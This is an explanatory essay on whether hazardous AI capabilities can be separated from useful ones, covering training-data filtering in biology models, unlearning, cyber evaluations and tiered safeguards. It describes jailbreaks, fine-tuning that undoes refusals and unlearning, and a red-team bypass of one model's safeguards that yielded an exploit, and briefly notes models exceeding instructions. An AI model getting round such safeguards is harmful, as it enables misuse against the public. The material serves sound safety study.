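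Experts disagree about how long the advantage will last. The Federation of American Scientists lists screening among its policy options as a "durable defense" at the point where digital designs become physical. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) are less confident, although their employer, Sentinel Bio, has championed screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they say that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then give it lower priority.

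The second condition holds for now because accurate gene-length DNA is difficult to make and relatively few companies sell it. Desktop synthesisers weaken it by letting a laboratory make its own DNA, so an outside company may not see the order. Few laboratories have one today, but the machines can make increasingly long strands. The new American policy requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under approved conditions. IFP says building in such controls now is far easier than refitting thousands of machines later, but it knows of nobody who works on the problem full-time.

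Selling a synthesiser is a little like publishing an AI model's weights, because the customer receives the capability rather than a single result. But a synthesiser cannot be copied like a file, and it needs a steady supply of chemicals. Rossa (2026), in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, surveyed eleven families of machines from nine vendors and found that the most capable and easiest to use depend on the manufacturer's own supplies. The paper has not been peer reviewed. If he is right, manufacturers could still check customers each time they sold a refill, which would preserve some control at the point of sale even when customers make the DNA themselves.

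## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of AI models

An AI company that publishes its model's weights cannot check each request the way a DNA company checks orders, but it can leave hazardous material out of the training data, a method called data exclusion. Developers have used it to build biology models that work well on most of life but badly on the viruses that worry people most. These models are the best evidence so far that some dangerous AI capabilities can be separated from useful ones. The evidence is weaker for general-purpose models, and a 2025 laboratory trial raised doubts about how much the missing facts matter.

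### Ignorance and refusal

The text used to train chatbots often includes hazardous information, and rewarding a model for refusing dangerous requests leaves that information in its weights. Users can sometimes extract it with a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes this kind of safeguard as easy to bypass in either way.

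Other researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished model with "unlearning" methods, which train it a little more so that its internal processing goes wrong whenever a forbidden topic comes up. The effect tends to be shallow. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques with several hundred or fewer steps of further training (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind much of that study, adds in a blog post of the same name that suppressing knowledge is only plausible where users must use an interface that the developer monitors.

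If a developer leaves a subject out of a model's training data, an attacker cannot extract knowledge of it from the model. The attacker would have to train the model on the subject, which takes suitable material as well as access to the weights. However, the developer must decide what to exclude before the most expensive stage of training, and the decision applies to every customer. A developer can quickly relax a refusal rule that turns out to be too strict, but restoring excluded knowledge properly may mean training the model again.

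### A DNA model without most viruses

The clearest results come from models trained on DNA instead of prose. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California developed with the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities, predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as the model behind a chatbot predicts the next piece of text. The larger of its two versions has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. They kept the viruses that infect bacteria.

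The team then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the letters of the excluded genomes poorly. For most organisms, it gives a damaging mutation a lower probability than a harmless one, so biologists can use its probabilities to guess which mutations matter. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, those probabilities did not correlate with laboratory measurements of the mutations' effects. When users prompted the model to write sequences for these viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*.

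Evo 2 did well on the rest of biology. It was competitive with the best specialised models at predicting the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins, and it beat them on RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. A classifier built on Evo 2 gave the best results yet for unexplained variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Evo 2 could also write plausible sequences as long as a yeast chromosome. So a hospital geneticist or a company that engineers yeast loses little or nothing, and the team could publish the weights, code and training data for anyone to use.

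This was easier with DNA than it would be with text, for two reasons. Genetic databases normally record which organism a sequence came from, so the team could remove whole groups of viruses by host without judging each entry. The excluded viruses also seem to differ enough from everything else that the model could not learn their rules from the trillions of letters left in its training data.

Other developers have taken similar steps. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model for studying large collections of viruses, notes that the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, filtered viral sequences and select agents from its training data. It also notes that the public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. The website's rule is a refusal rather than an exclusion, because it restricts what users can request regardless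 of what the model has learned.

Leaving virus data out of AI models mainly hurts virologists. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces the model LucaVirus, says that a combination of technical and biosafety problems has limited the use of the Evo models and their rivals in virology. The LucaVirus team responded by building a model specifically for viruses. The Protein Set Transformer team also trained on viruses and judged the risk to be low because only 0.2 percent of its training viruses infect humans, only four of those are on the US government's list of bioterrorism agents, and the model represents nothing smaller than a whole protein. That assessment is reasonable, but the developers made it themselves. Another team could judge the risk less carefully, and the Evo 2 team's decision to leave out virus data does not stop others from training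 on it, because the data is public.

A government that wanted everyone to leave dangerous knowledge out of their models would therefore have to control the data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* cites Evo 2 as evidence that the contents of a dataset affect what a model can do. It points out that companies and states hold biological data that outsiders cannot see, so outsiders cannot easily tell what a model might do after training on that data. The paper proposes governing the "embargo window", the period before a capable biological model spreads. It argues that evaluations in that period should account for what the model could gain from extra data, which a test of the current model would miss.

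Restricting the data themselves would work better for new data than for data already published, such as the genomes of the best-known viruses, because nobody can recall the existing copies. It is most promising for large new sets of measurements that link changes in a virus to changes in its behaviour. A repository could release these only to approved researchers, much as the select agent rules limit who can obtain dangerous microbes, but a single leak could lead to any number of copies. Researchers without approval would also find it harder to check published results.

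### Filtering what a chatbot reads

The text used to train a general-purpose model does not come with labels marking hazardous biology. The same fact may appear in a journal article, a news story and an examination question, surrounded by material that every biology student needs. A developer has to build a filter that finds hazardous passages among hundreds of millions of documents, and then train a model to see what difference the filter made.

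O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, filtered dangerous material out of a model's training data. Soon afterwards, researchers at Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues instead let the model read the unwanted material but confined what it learned from it to a small set of weights that they could delete.

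| | Weights in the model | Material filtered or confined | Hazardous or target knowledge | General ability | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict filter | 6.9 billion | 8.4% of documents in main training, 9.4% in the final stage | Multiple choice: 43.0% to 35.4%. Without options: 36.3% to 24.4% | Average of four tests: 56.1% to 55.5% | Under 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Not published | Not published | Multiple choice: 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop | Not published |
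| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles, 3.7% of the text | Worse prediction of biology text than after filtering | Slightly worse prediction of other text | 5 to 6% |

The first two experiments used a public test called WMDP, whose questions cover subjects close to weapons work without being hazardous themselves. Random guessing scores about 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues, who used only the biology questions, found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. They dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

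The filter began with a list of technical terms. The strict version deleted any document containing two or more of them. A gentler version passed those documents to a small AI classifier, which restored those it classified as harmless. After strict filtering, the model's lead over random guessing shrank by a little over two-fifths on the multiple-choice questions and disappeared on the version without answer options. Its general scores hardly changed.

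More importantly, the filtered models resisted tampering. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

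Chen and colleagues filtered training data for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They report this as a 33 percent reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. With such a low starting score, the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with good knowledge of the subject, though it is fair evidence that filtering can spare general ability.

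The researchers compared six kinds of classifier for filtering the training data. The most accurate on test documents they had written themselves used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model that was too expensive to run on the whole training set. When they used it only to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the finished model's hazardous score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ from the test documents, and that a written instruction cannot easily capture what makes a passage harmful.

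Neither experiment settles how well filtering works on the largest commercial models, and the developers best placed to test it at that scale have published the least about it. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of the open-weight model it released that August. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned such filtering at the time, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had measured success. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and had the original idea for the study, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive". They have commercial reasons for this, and they worry about copyright claims.

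More precise filters may keep more of the useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests filters that remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a valuable article can stay in the training data without its dangerous passage. Its experiments suggest that this method is cost-effective at scale and does not require perfect labels.

### Knowledge in removable weights

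Any filter makes mistakes, and a large model may learn a lot from the few hazardous documents the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues designed their method, selective gradient masking, to tolerate such mistakes. Before training, they reserved a small share of the weights in each layer for the unwanted subject, biology. When the model trained on a document labelled as biology, only the reserved weights could change. For some of the other documents, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining text, including any biology the labels had missed, could change every weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

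The method works because, once the reserved weights have started to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology passage mostly changes those weights rather than the others. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens. Leakage of Spanish into the remaining weights also shrank as they made the models bigger.

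In the Wikipedia experiment, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general performance. The removal was also hard to reverse by retraining. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, the same amount as a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model put through a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

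This method costs more than filtering. If a training run cost $100 million in computing, O'Brien's method would add less than $1 million and this one perhaps $5 million or $6 million. But a single run yields two products. The developer can keep the complete model for customers it trusts, such as medical researchers, and sell or publish a version with the reserved weights deleted. The dangerous capability would then be separable from the product within one model.

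So far this is a very small demonstration. The model had 254 million weights, which Shilov and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems. It was too small to get a meaningful score on WMDP, so they measured how well it predicted biology text instead, and could not show that a dangerous ability had been removed. They also removed biology as a whole, which is a bigger and easier target than hazardous biology alone.

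They also used a simpler design than many modern models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called "experts". *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to this design by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. Training on hazardous text can change only those experts and the routers, while general text has to pass through the original experts. This is meant to make the original experts, which are trained to work alone on general text, gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they had.

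### How the knowledge can return

A user can give a filtered model the facts it is missing. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without the right research abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. A model with a web search tool could find such material itself. Adding one of the later safeguards to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstracts.

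This matters less when the text is easy to find, because a person who can find it can also read it. The AI then adds only its ability to explain and apply the text, which could still be a considerable help to a beginner facing a specialist paper.

An attacker's other route is to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of training can probably manage thousands. Their long attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP and its associated datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This protection would weaken if someone compiled and leaked such a collection, or if a capable AI could write one.

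It is less clear whether a strong model could reason its way back to what its developers left out. Neither language-model experiment with published sizes tested this, because the models were too small to reason well. Much of biology follows from general principles that the permitted textbooks teach. A model can also learn some biology from neighbouring subjects, as one did from articles on medicine and chemistry when Shilov and colleagues filtered out only the biology articles.

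Some facts can only be learned by experiment. Evo 2 offers some evidence of this, since it was trained on DNA from every other kind of life and still could not predict which mutations mattered in a human virus. But Evo 2 only completes sequences, whereas a general-purpose model can also form hypotheses, look up papers and propose tests. Excluding knowledge from a model will therefore probably remain effective longer for detailed experimental findings that are hard to find elsewhere than for general understanding.

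In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He writes that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold as models improve. This warning is persuasive partly because it limits the importance of his own best-known result. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material that someone gives it.

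O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Filtering is also less suited to preventing hacking than biological misuse, because much of what a hacker needs to know is in the ordinary code from which models learn to program.

### What novices did in a laboratory

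Excluding data from an AI model's training is useful only if a lack of knowledge is what stops people from making a weapon. Biologists have long argued that a lack of hands-on skill is the greater obstacle, because written instructions leave out much of what experienced workers do without thinking. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners overcome that obstacle.

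In a study over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people from around Boston worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

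The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people with AI trusted it somewhat less as the weeks passed.

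The other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a gap that chance could just about explain. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After pooling the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

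Only nine people finished the central tasks, so the main comparison can't show whether AI had a moderate effect. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are enough to conclude that AI in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months, but the trial could have missed a real and worrying improvement.

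The age of the models is a more serious limit. AI companies have since replaced all of them with stronger ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They point to newer biology tools that make fewer mistakes in analysing sequences, a task the models in the trial often did badly. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and more practised users might have got more help from it. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they practised the steps separately rather than combining them into one project.

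The trial did not compare filtered with unfiltered models, so it provides only indirect evidence about data exclusion. The models had been trained on a wide range of biology texts and could score well on written tests, yet few beginners who used them completed the work. If a lack of facts was not what held these beginners back, removing facts from the models would have made little difference to them. Exclusion might hinder trained biologists more, because they already have the practical skill, can recognise a wrong answer and may lack only a few specific findings.

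Knowledge of how to grow human cells, the task on which AI seemed to help most, is also hard to leave out of a model. Companies that make vaccines and antibody drugs grow human cells routinely, and a filter that removed this knowledge would make the model worse for all of them. If the most useful help for an attacker is patient coaching in ordinary lab techniques, a model that provides what those companies buy can also provide that help.

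### What vaccine and drug makers would lose

Filtering takes little computation, and a programmer or an office manager would not notice that a model knew less virology. But it can substantially hinder people who work on infectious disease and a few neighbouring subjects, because they often need the excluded knowledge. For example, a vaccine designer wants to know which mutations might help a virus escape the immune system, and Evo 2 is a poor tool for this because it fails to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses.

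The hazardous material also includes some plainly commercial biology. One of the six categories in WMDP's biology test covers viral vectors, the modified viruses that companies use to deliver gene therapies. A developer who filtered until a model failed the whole test would remove knowledge that a gene-therapy company expects its software to have.

Filtering errors add to the loss of useful knowledge. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier that O'Brien's team built catches 98 percent of its targets, but 56 percent of the documents it flags for deletion are false alarms, and many of these presumably concern legitimate biology. Chen and colleagues found that performance fell most in chemistry and biology when they made their filter too aggressive. At the setting they chose, the loss in those subjects was not significant, but they tested general academic questions, and a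 company developing an antiviral drug would ask harder and narrower ones.

Developers could restore some of the excluded knowledge for customers they have vetted. Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping a complete version of the model. O'Brien and colleagues mention another possibility, which is to connect a filtered model to a restricted database when a vetted scientist logs in. The main weakness of data exclusion is that a model can use facts it never learned if it is given them, and here that would help legitimate users. This approach requires the company to host the model and know who its customers are.

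If a model's weights are open, scientists can restore the knowledge themselves by training the model on virus data, as researchers have already done with some of the models that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes. A large drug company has the data and staff for this, but a university laboratory with a small budget may not, and it is also more likely to depend on free models. Shilov and colleagues cite some evidence that knowledge added after training is less effective than knowledge present from the start, so even the drug company may end up with a somewhat worse tool.

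## Hacking skill and the market for coding

Hacking skill is harder to remove from an AI model than virology, because it depends largely on understanding how programs work, which is what programmers pay AI companies for. Hacking is therefore the best example for the argument that AI's hazards can't be separated from its products. The evidence supports that argument for the skill itself, though less firmly than people often claim. Instead of removing the skill, AI companies have tried selling the same model with different restrictions for different customers. This keeps most of the product on sale, but it frustrates honest users and works only until similar models are free to download.

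### The same work for repair and attack

Suppose a hospital's booking program displays patients' records without checking who is asking for them. A programmer who wants to add the missing check and a thief who wants to read the records can both find the flaw by reading the code and seeing what it does, which is sometimes different from what its author intended.

Security specialists call such a weakness a vulnerability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, explains that an attacker has to find a vulnerability and also develop an exploit, a way of using it to make the program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI treats these as two capabilities. It seems possible to divide the product the same way, since someone who only wants to fix a program could in theory do without the exploit.

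Defenders want exploits too. A search for flaws usually produces many false alarms, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch attributes the low rate of false alarms from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, partly to its skill at producing exploits. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried the model, noted that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious one, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would still be useful, though its users would spend more time checking its work.

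Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and reported four false alarms. Other AI tools had already checked the same code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model found more advanced problems than those tools had. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws is harder to judge. The newest part of the hazard is therefore exploit development, which defenders need somewhat less than finding flaws.

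### What Anthropic trained for

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post on the company's security research site, that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons. They were most worried that it could carry an attack from a flaw to a finished intrusion.

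Anthropic says it did not set out to build a model skilled at hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company did not train the model on security tasks, and that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A notice from Old Dominion University (2026) about the same announcement, however, described the model as honed for security work.

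Anthropic's system card, which describes the company's tests of the model, records a striking improvement over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). This fits the company's account, because a model specially trained to hack might have improved at little else. But outsiders cannot check what went into the training. The claim is also narrower than it first appears, because public code includes many repairs of old security flaws, often with notes on what was wrong. A model can learn a good deal about hacking from these without any exercise that its developer would label as security.

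A second company, OpenAI, soon reached a similar level with GPT-5.5, so the first model's hacking ability is less likely to be an accident of one company's training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI wrote that further increases could follow quickly if hacking ability is a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding. AISI presented this explanation only as a possibility, a qualification that press accounts tend to omit.

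### Scores that rise together

If hacking skill comes with general ability, models that do better on other tests should also do better on tests of hacking. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on twelve general tests, such as mathematics problems and medical questions, into a single general score. They weighted the tests so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71 percent. They then ranked the models by general score and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues later used on their filtered models.

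The two rankings were very similar. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the correlation was 0.86 for the cybersecurity questions, 0.875 for biology and 0.81 for chemistry. (The published figures are negative because Ren and colleagues count ignorance of these subjects as safer.) For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing. However, a model can know the answers to WMDP's questions without being able to break into a computer system, as was usually the case in 2024.

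More recent analyses have looked for a common factor, a single underlying quantity that would explain why a model that does well on one test does well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one strong factor across 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found one in a much smaller set. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), by the Oxford researcher Zhu (not the molecular biologist who works on mirror ribosomes), uses the largest battery of tests. Four of its twelve tests imitate paid professional work, including work at a computer's command line, and they did not form a separate factor.

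| | Models with complete scores | General tests | Difference in scores that one factor captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These results are less independent than they look. Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes rankings of models. Zhu's models also include the same system at several settings. None of Zhu's twelve tests or the five in *The Rise and Fall of G* measures hacking. They show that coding ability correlates with general ability, but linking coding to hacking also requires Ren's older result or the newer hacking tests.

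A single number describes a model's abilities well but not completely. *The Rise and Fall of G* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between an older test of writing code and a difficult test of general knowledge, though this may rest on as few as five models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts that the first analysis of this kind found three separable abilities, the largest being comprehension. With the statistical methods that worked best, Zhu also predicted a model's missing test scores slightly better from several factors than from one.

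### A simulated attack on a company

AISI has tested models' hacking skill directly since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model must find a weakness in a small target system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level versions before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

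Such puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may take weeks and involve many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to complete control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and on a simulated industrial control system. The models got further when given more computation, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

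In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole company network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the company network in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete the industrial simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts.

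The simulations were easier than most real targets because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company systems once someone has given it network access, but that it cannot tell from these tests whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

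The trend over time shows more directly whether hacking and coding skill go together. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for hacking tasks. Using figures from METR, a non-profit that makes similar measurements, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the hacking trend, but their scores on AISI's longest tasks were too close to perfect to show by how much.

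Epoch AI's index of hacking ability avoids some of this difficulty because its roughly fifteen tests include newer and harder ones. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. In a later edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend.

### Why correlation is not enough

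An AI model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost anything, because it has usually been trained with more computation and better methods. Two skills can therefore correlate across models without one depending on the other, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Epoch AI found that benchmark rankings typically correlate at 0.73, and almost as strongly between different subjects (0.68) as within one (0.79), but it warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures.

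Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the common factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of what the tests had in common by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5 to just under 60 percent. Zhu had decided in advance that only a fall of 15 points or more would confirm the hypothesis, so the hypothesis narrowly failed. Something besides release date does connect the tests. But part of what changes with release date is real progress in training, so the adjustment cannot cleanly separate the two.

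Biology provides a better reason to doubt that a dangerous capability is inseparable from general ability because the two are correlated. In Ren's 2024 study, hazardous biology knowledge tracked general ability slightly more closely than hazardous cyber knowledge did. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues largely removed hazardous biology knowledge without removing general ability, by excluding data from training. The correlation came from models trained on roughly the same things, so it was not evidence of what would happen when a developer deliberately changed the training data.

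The equivalent experiment for hacking has hardly begun. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a week after announcing the restrictions on Mythos Preview, and said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The Decoder described the result as a large improvement in coding with hacking deliberately held back. If a company can do that at will, coding skill and hacking skill are separable to a useful degree.

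However, the public evidence does not show how well the reduction worked. Opus 4.7 is worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so it would probably have been worse anyway. A fair test would compare Opus 4.7 with and without the reduction, on both hacking and difficult programming. It would also have to check whether customers could restore the skill with a few examples. Some older evidence supports separation. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that training on code failed to carry over to security tasks, but Mythos Preview suggests this no longer holds for the strongest models.

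Even a successful experiment might remove less hacking skill than it seemed to. To develop an exploit, a model must follow a program through thousands of operations and keep trying when an approach fails. A programmer uses the same abilities to find the cause of a crash. A developer could probably keep a model unfamiliar with specialised hacking techniques, but making it bad at the underlying reasoning would also make it a bad programmer. It therefore seems unlikely that a developer could do more than delay a model's hacking ability by some months.

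### What customers are paying for

A ban on models above some level of hacking skill would mainly affect people who have no interest in hacking. Anthropic sells its public models through a chat service, a programming tool called Claude Code, and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of these customers want help with their own software or paperwork. If they could not buy the strongest models, they would have to use older ones, and the developers would lose the income that pays for training new models.

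Some customers do want the hacking skill itself. Many companies pay specialists to attack their systems with permission, which is called penetration testing. Palo Alto Networks told Anthropic that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of this work in under three weeks. Members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, paid $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote, with Anthropic covering up to $100 million of the bill. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network. At Glasswing prices, an attempt that used all of them would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote. A large company might well pay that to learn how an intruder could take over its network, and so might a criminal who expected a large ransom.

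Hacking skill is therefore more like botulinum toxin than enhanced bird flu, because lawful customers also buy the harmful effect. But a seller can learn much less from the quantity a customer buys than it could with the toxin. A security firm and a criminal might use the same number of tokens, so the seller has to look at what each customer is doing.

Checking customers' requests would cost an AI company much less than a ban on its best models. Suppose a company earned $10 billion a year from programmers. A ban would put most of that at risk. Checks would cost the salaries of the people who run them and the business of customers who left because they found the checks annoying. If 2 percent of the programmers left, the company would lose $200 million a year. An AI company has good reason to accept such a loss if the alternative is a ban, or a disaster that leads to one.

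### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners who defend important software. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that the two are identical except for their safeguards, so the general public and the Glasswing partners use the same weights.

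Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards. The company trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and stop the model when a request or an answer looks like a harmful cyber task, and it reviews past use for signs of misuse. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working to prevent misuse by moving people from other teams.

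The classifiers have to sort requests that range from harmless, such as help with an ordinary program, to plainly harmful, such as a request for a complete attack. Requests in between, such as a search for vulnerabilities, might come from an attacker or a defender, and Anthropic blocks them for Fable 5. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that an attacker who slips past the classifier is more likely to get something harmless than something dangerous. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected it to frustrate users, but accepted that in order to sell the model's other abilities widely.

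OpenAI takes a similar approach. It rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cyber ability, the most serious level on its scale, but still sells it in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Someone refused by one company therefore gains little by taking the same request to the other.

Sorting customers protects only against people who misuse a model, not against a model that exceeds its instructions while doing a lawful job.

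### Why Fable 5 disappeared for nineteen days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. The order, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce, barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from accessing them. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

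The government had learned of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. The eight included Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with published weights.

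If that is right, the government took a general-purpose product off the market over an ability that people could already get elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but some of it rests on more than the company's word, since Amazon and the government both reviewed the evidence and the government lifted the order. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Department of Commerce, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. But officials had to decide in June, before anyone had finished these comparisons, and a bypass that exposes one minor skill can at first look much like one that exposes everything.

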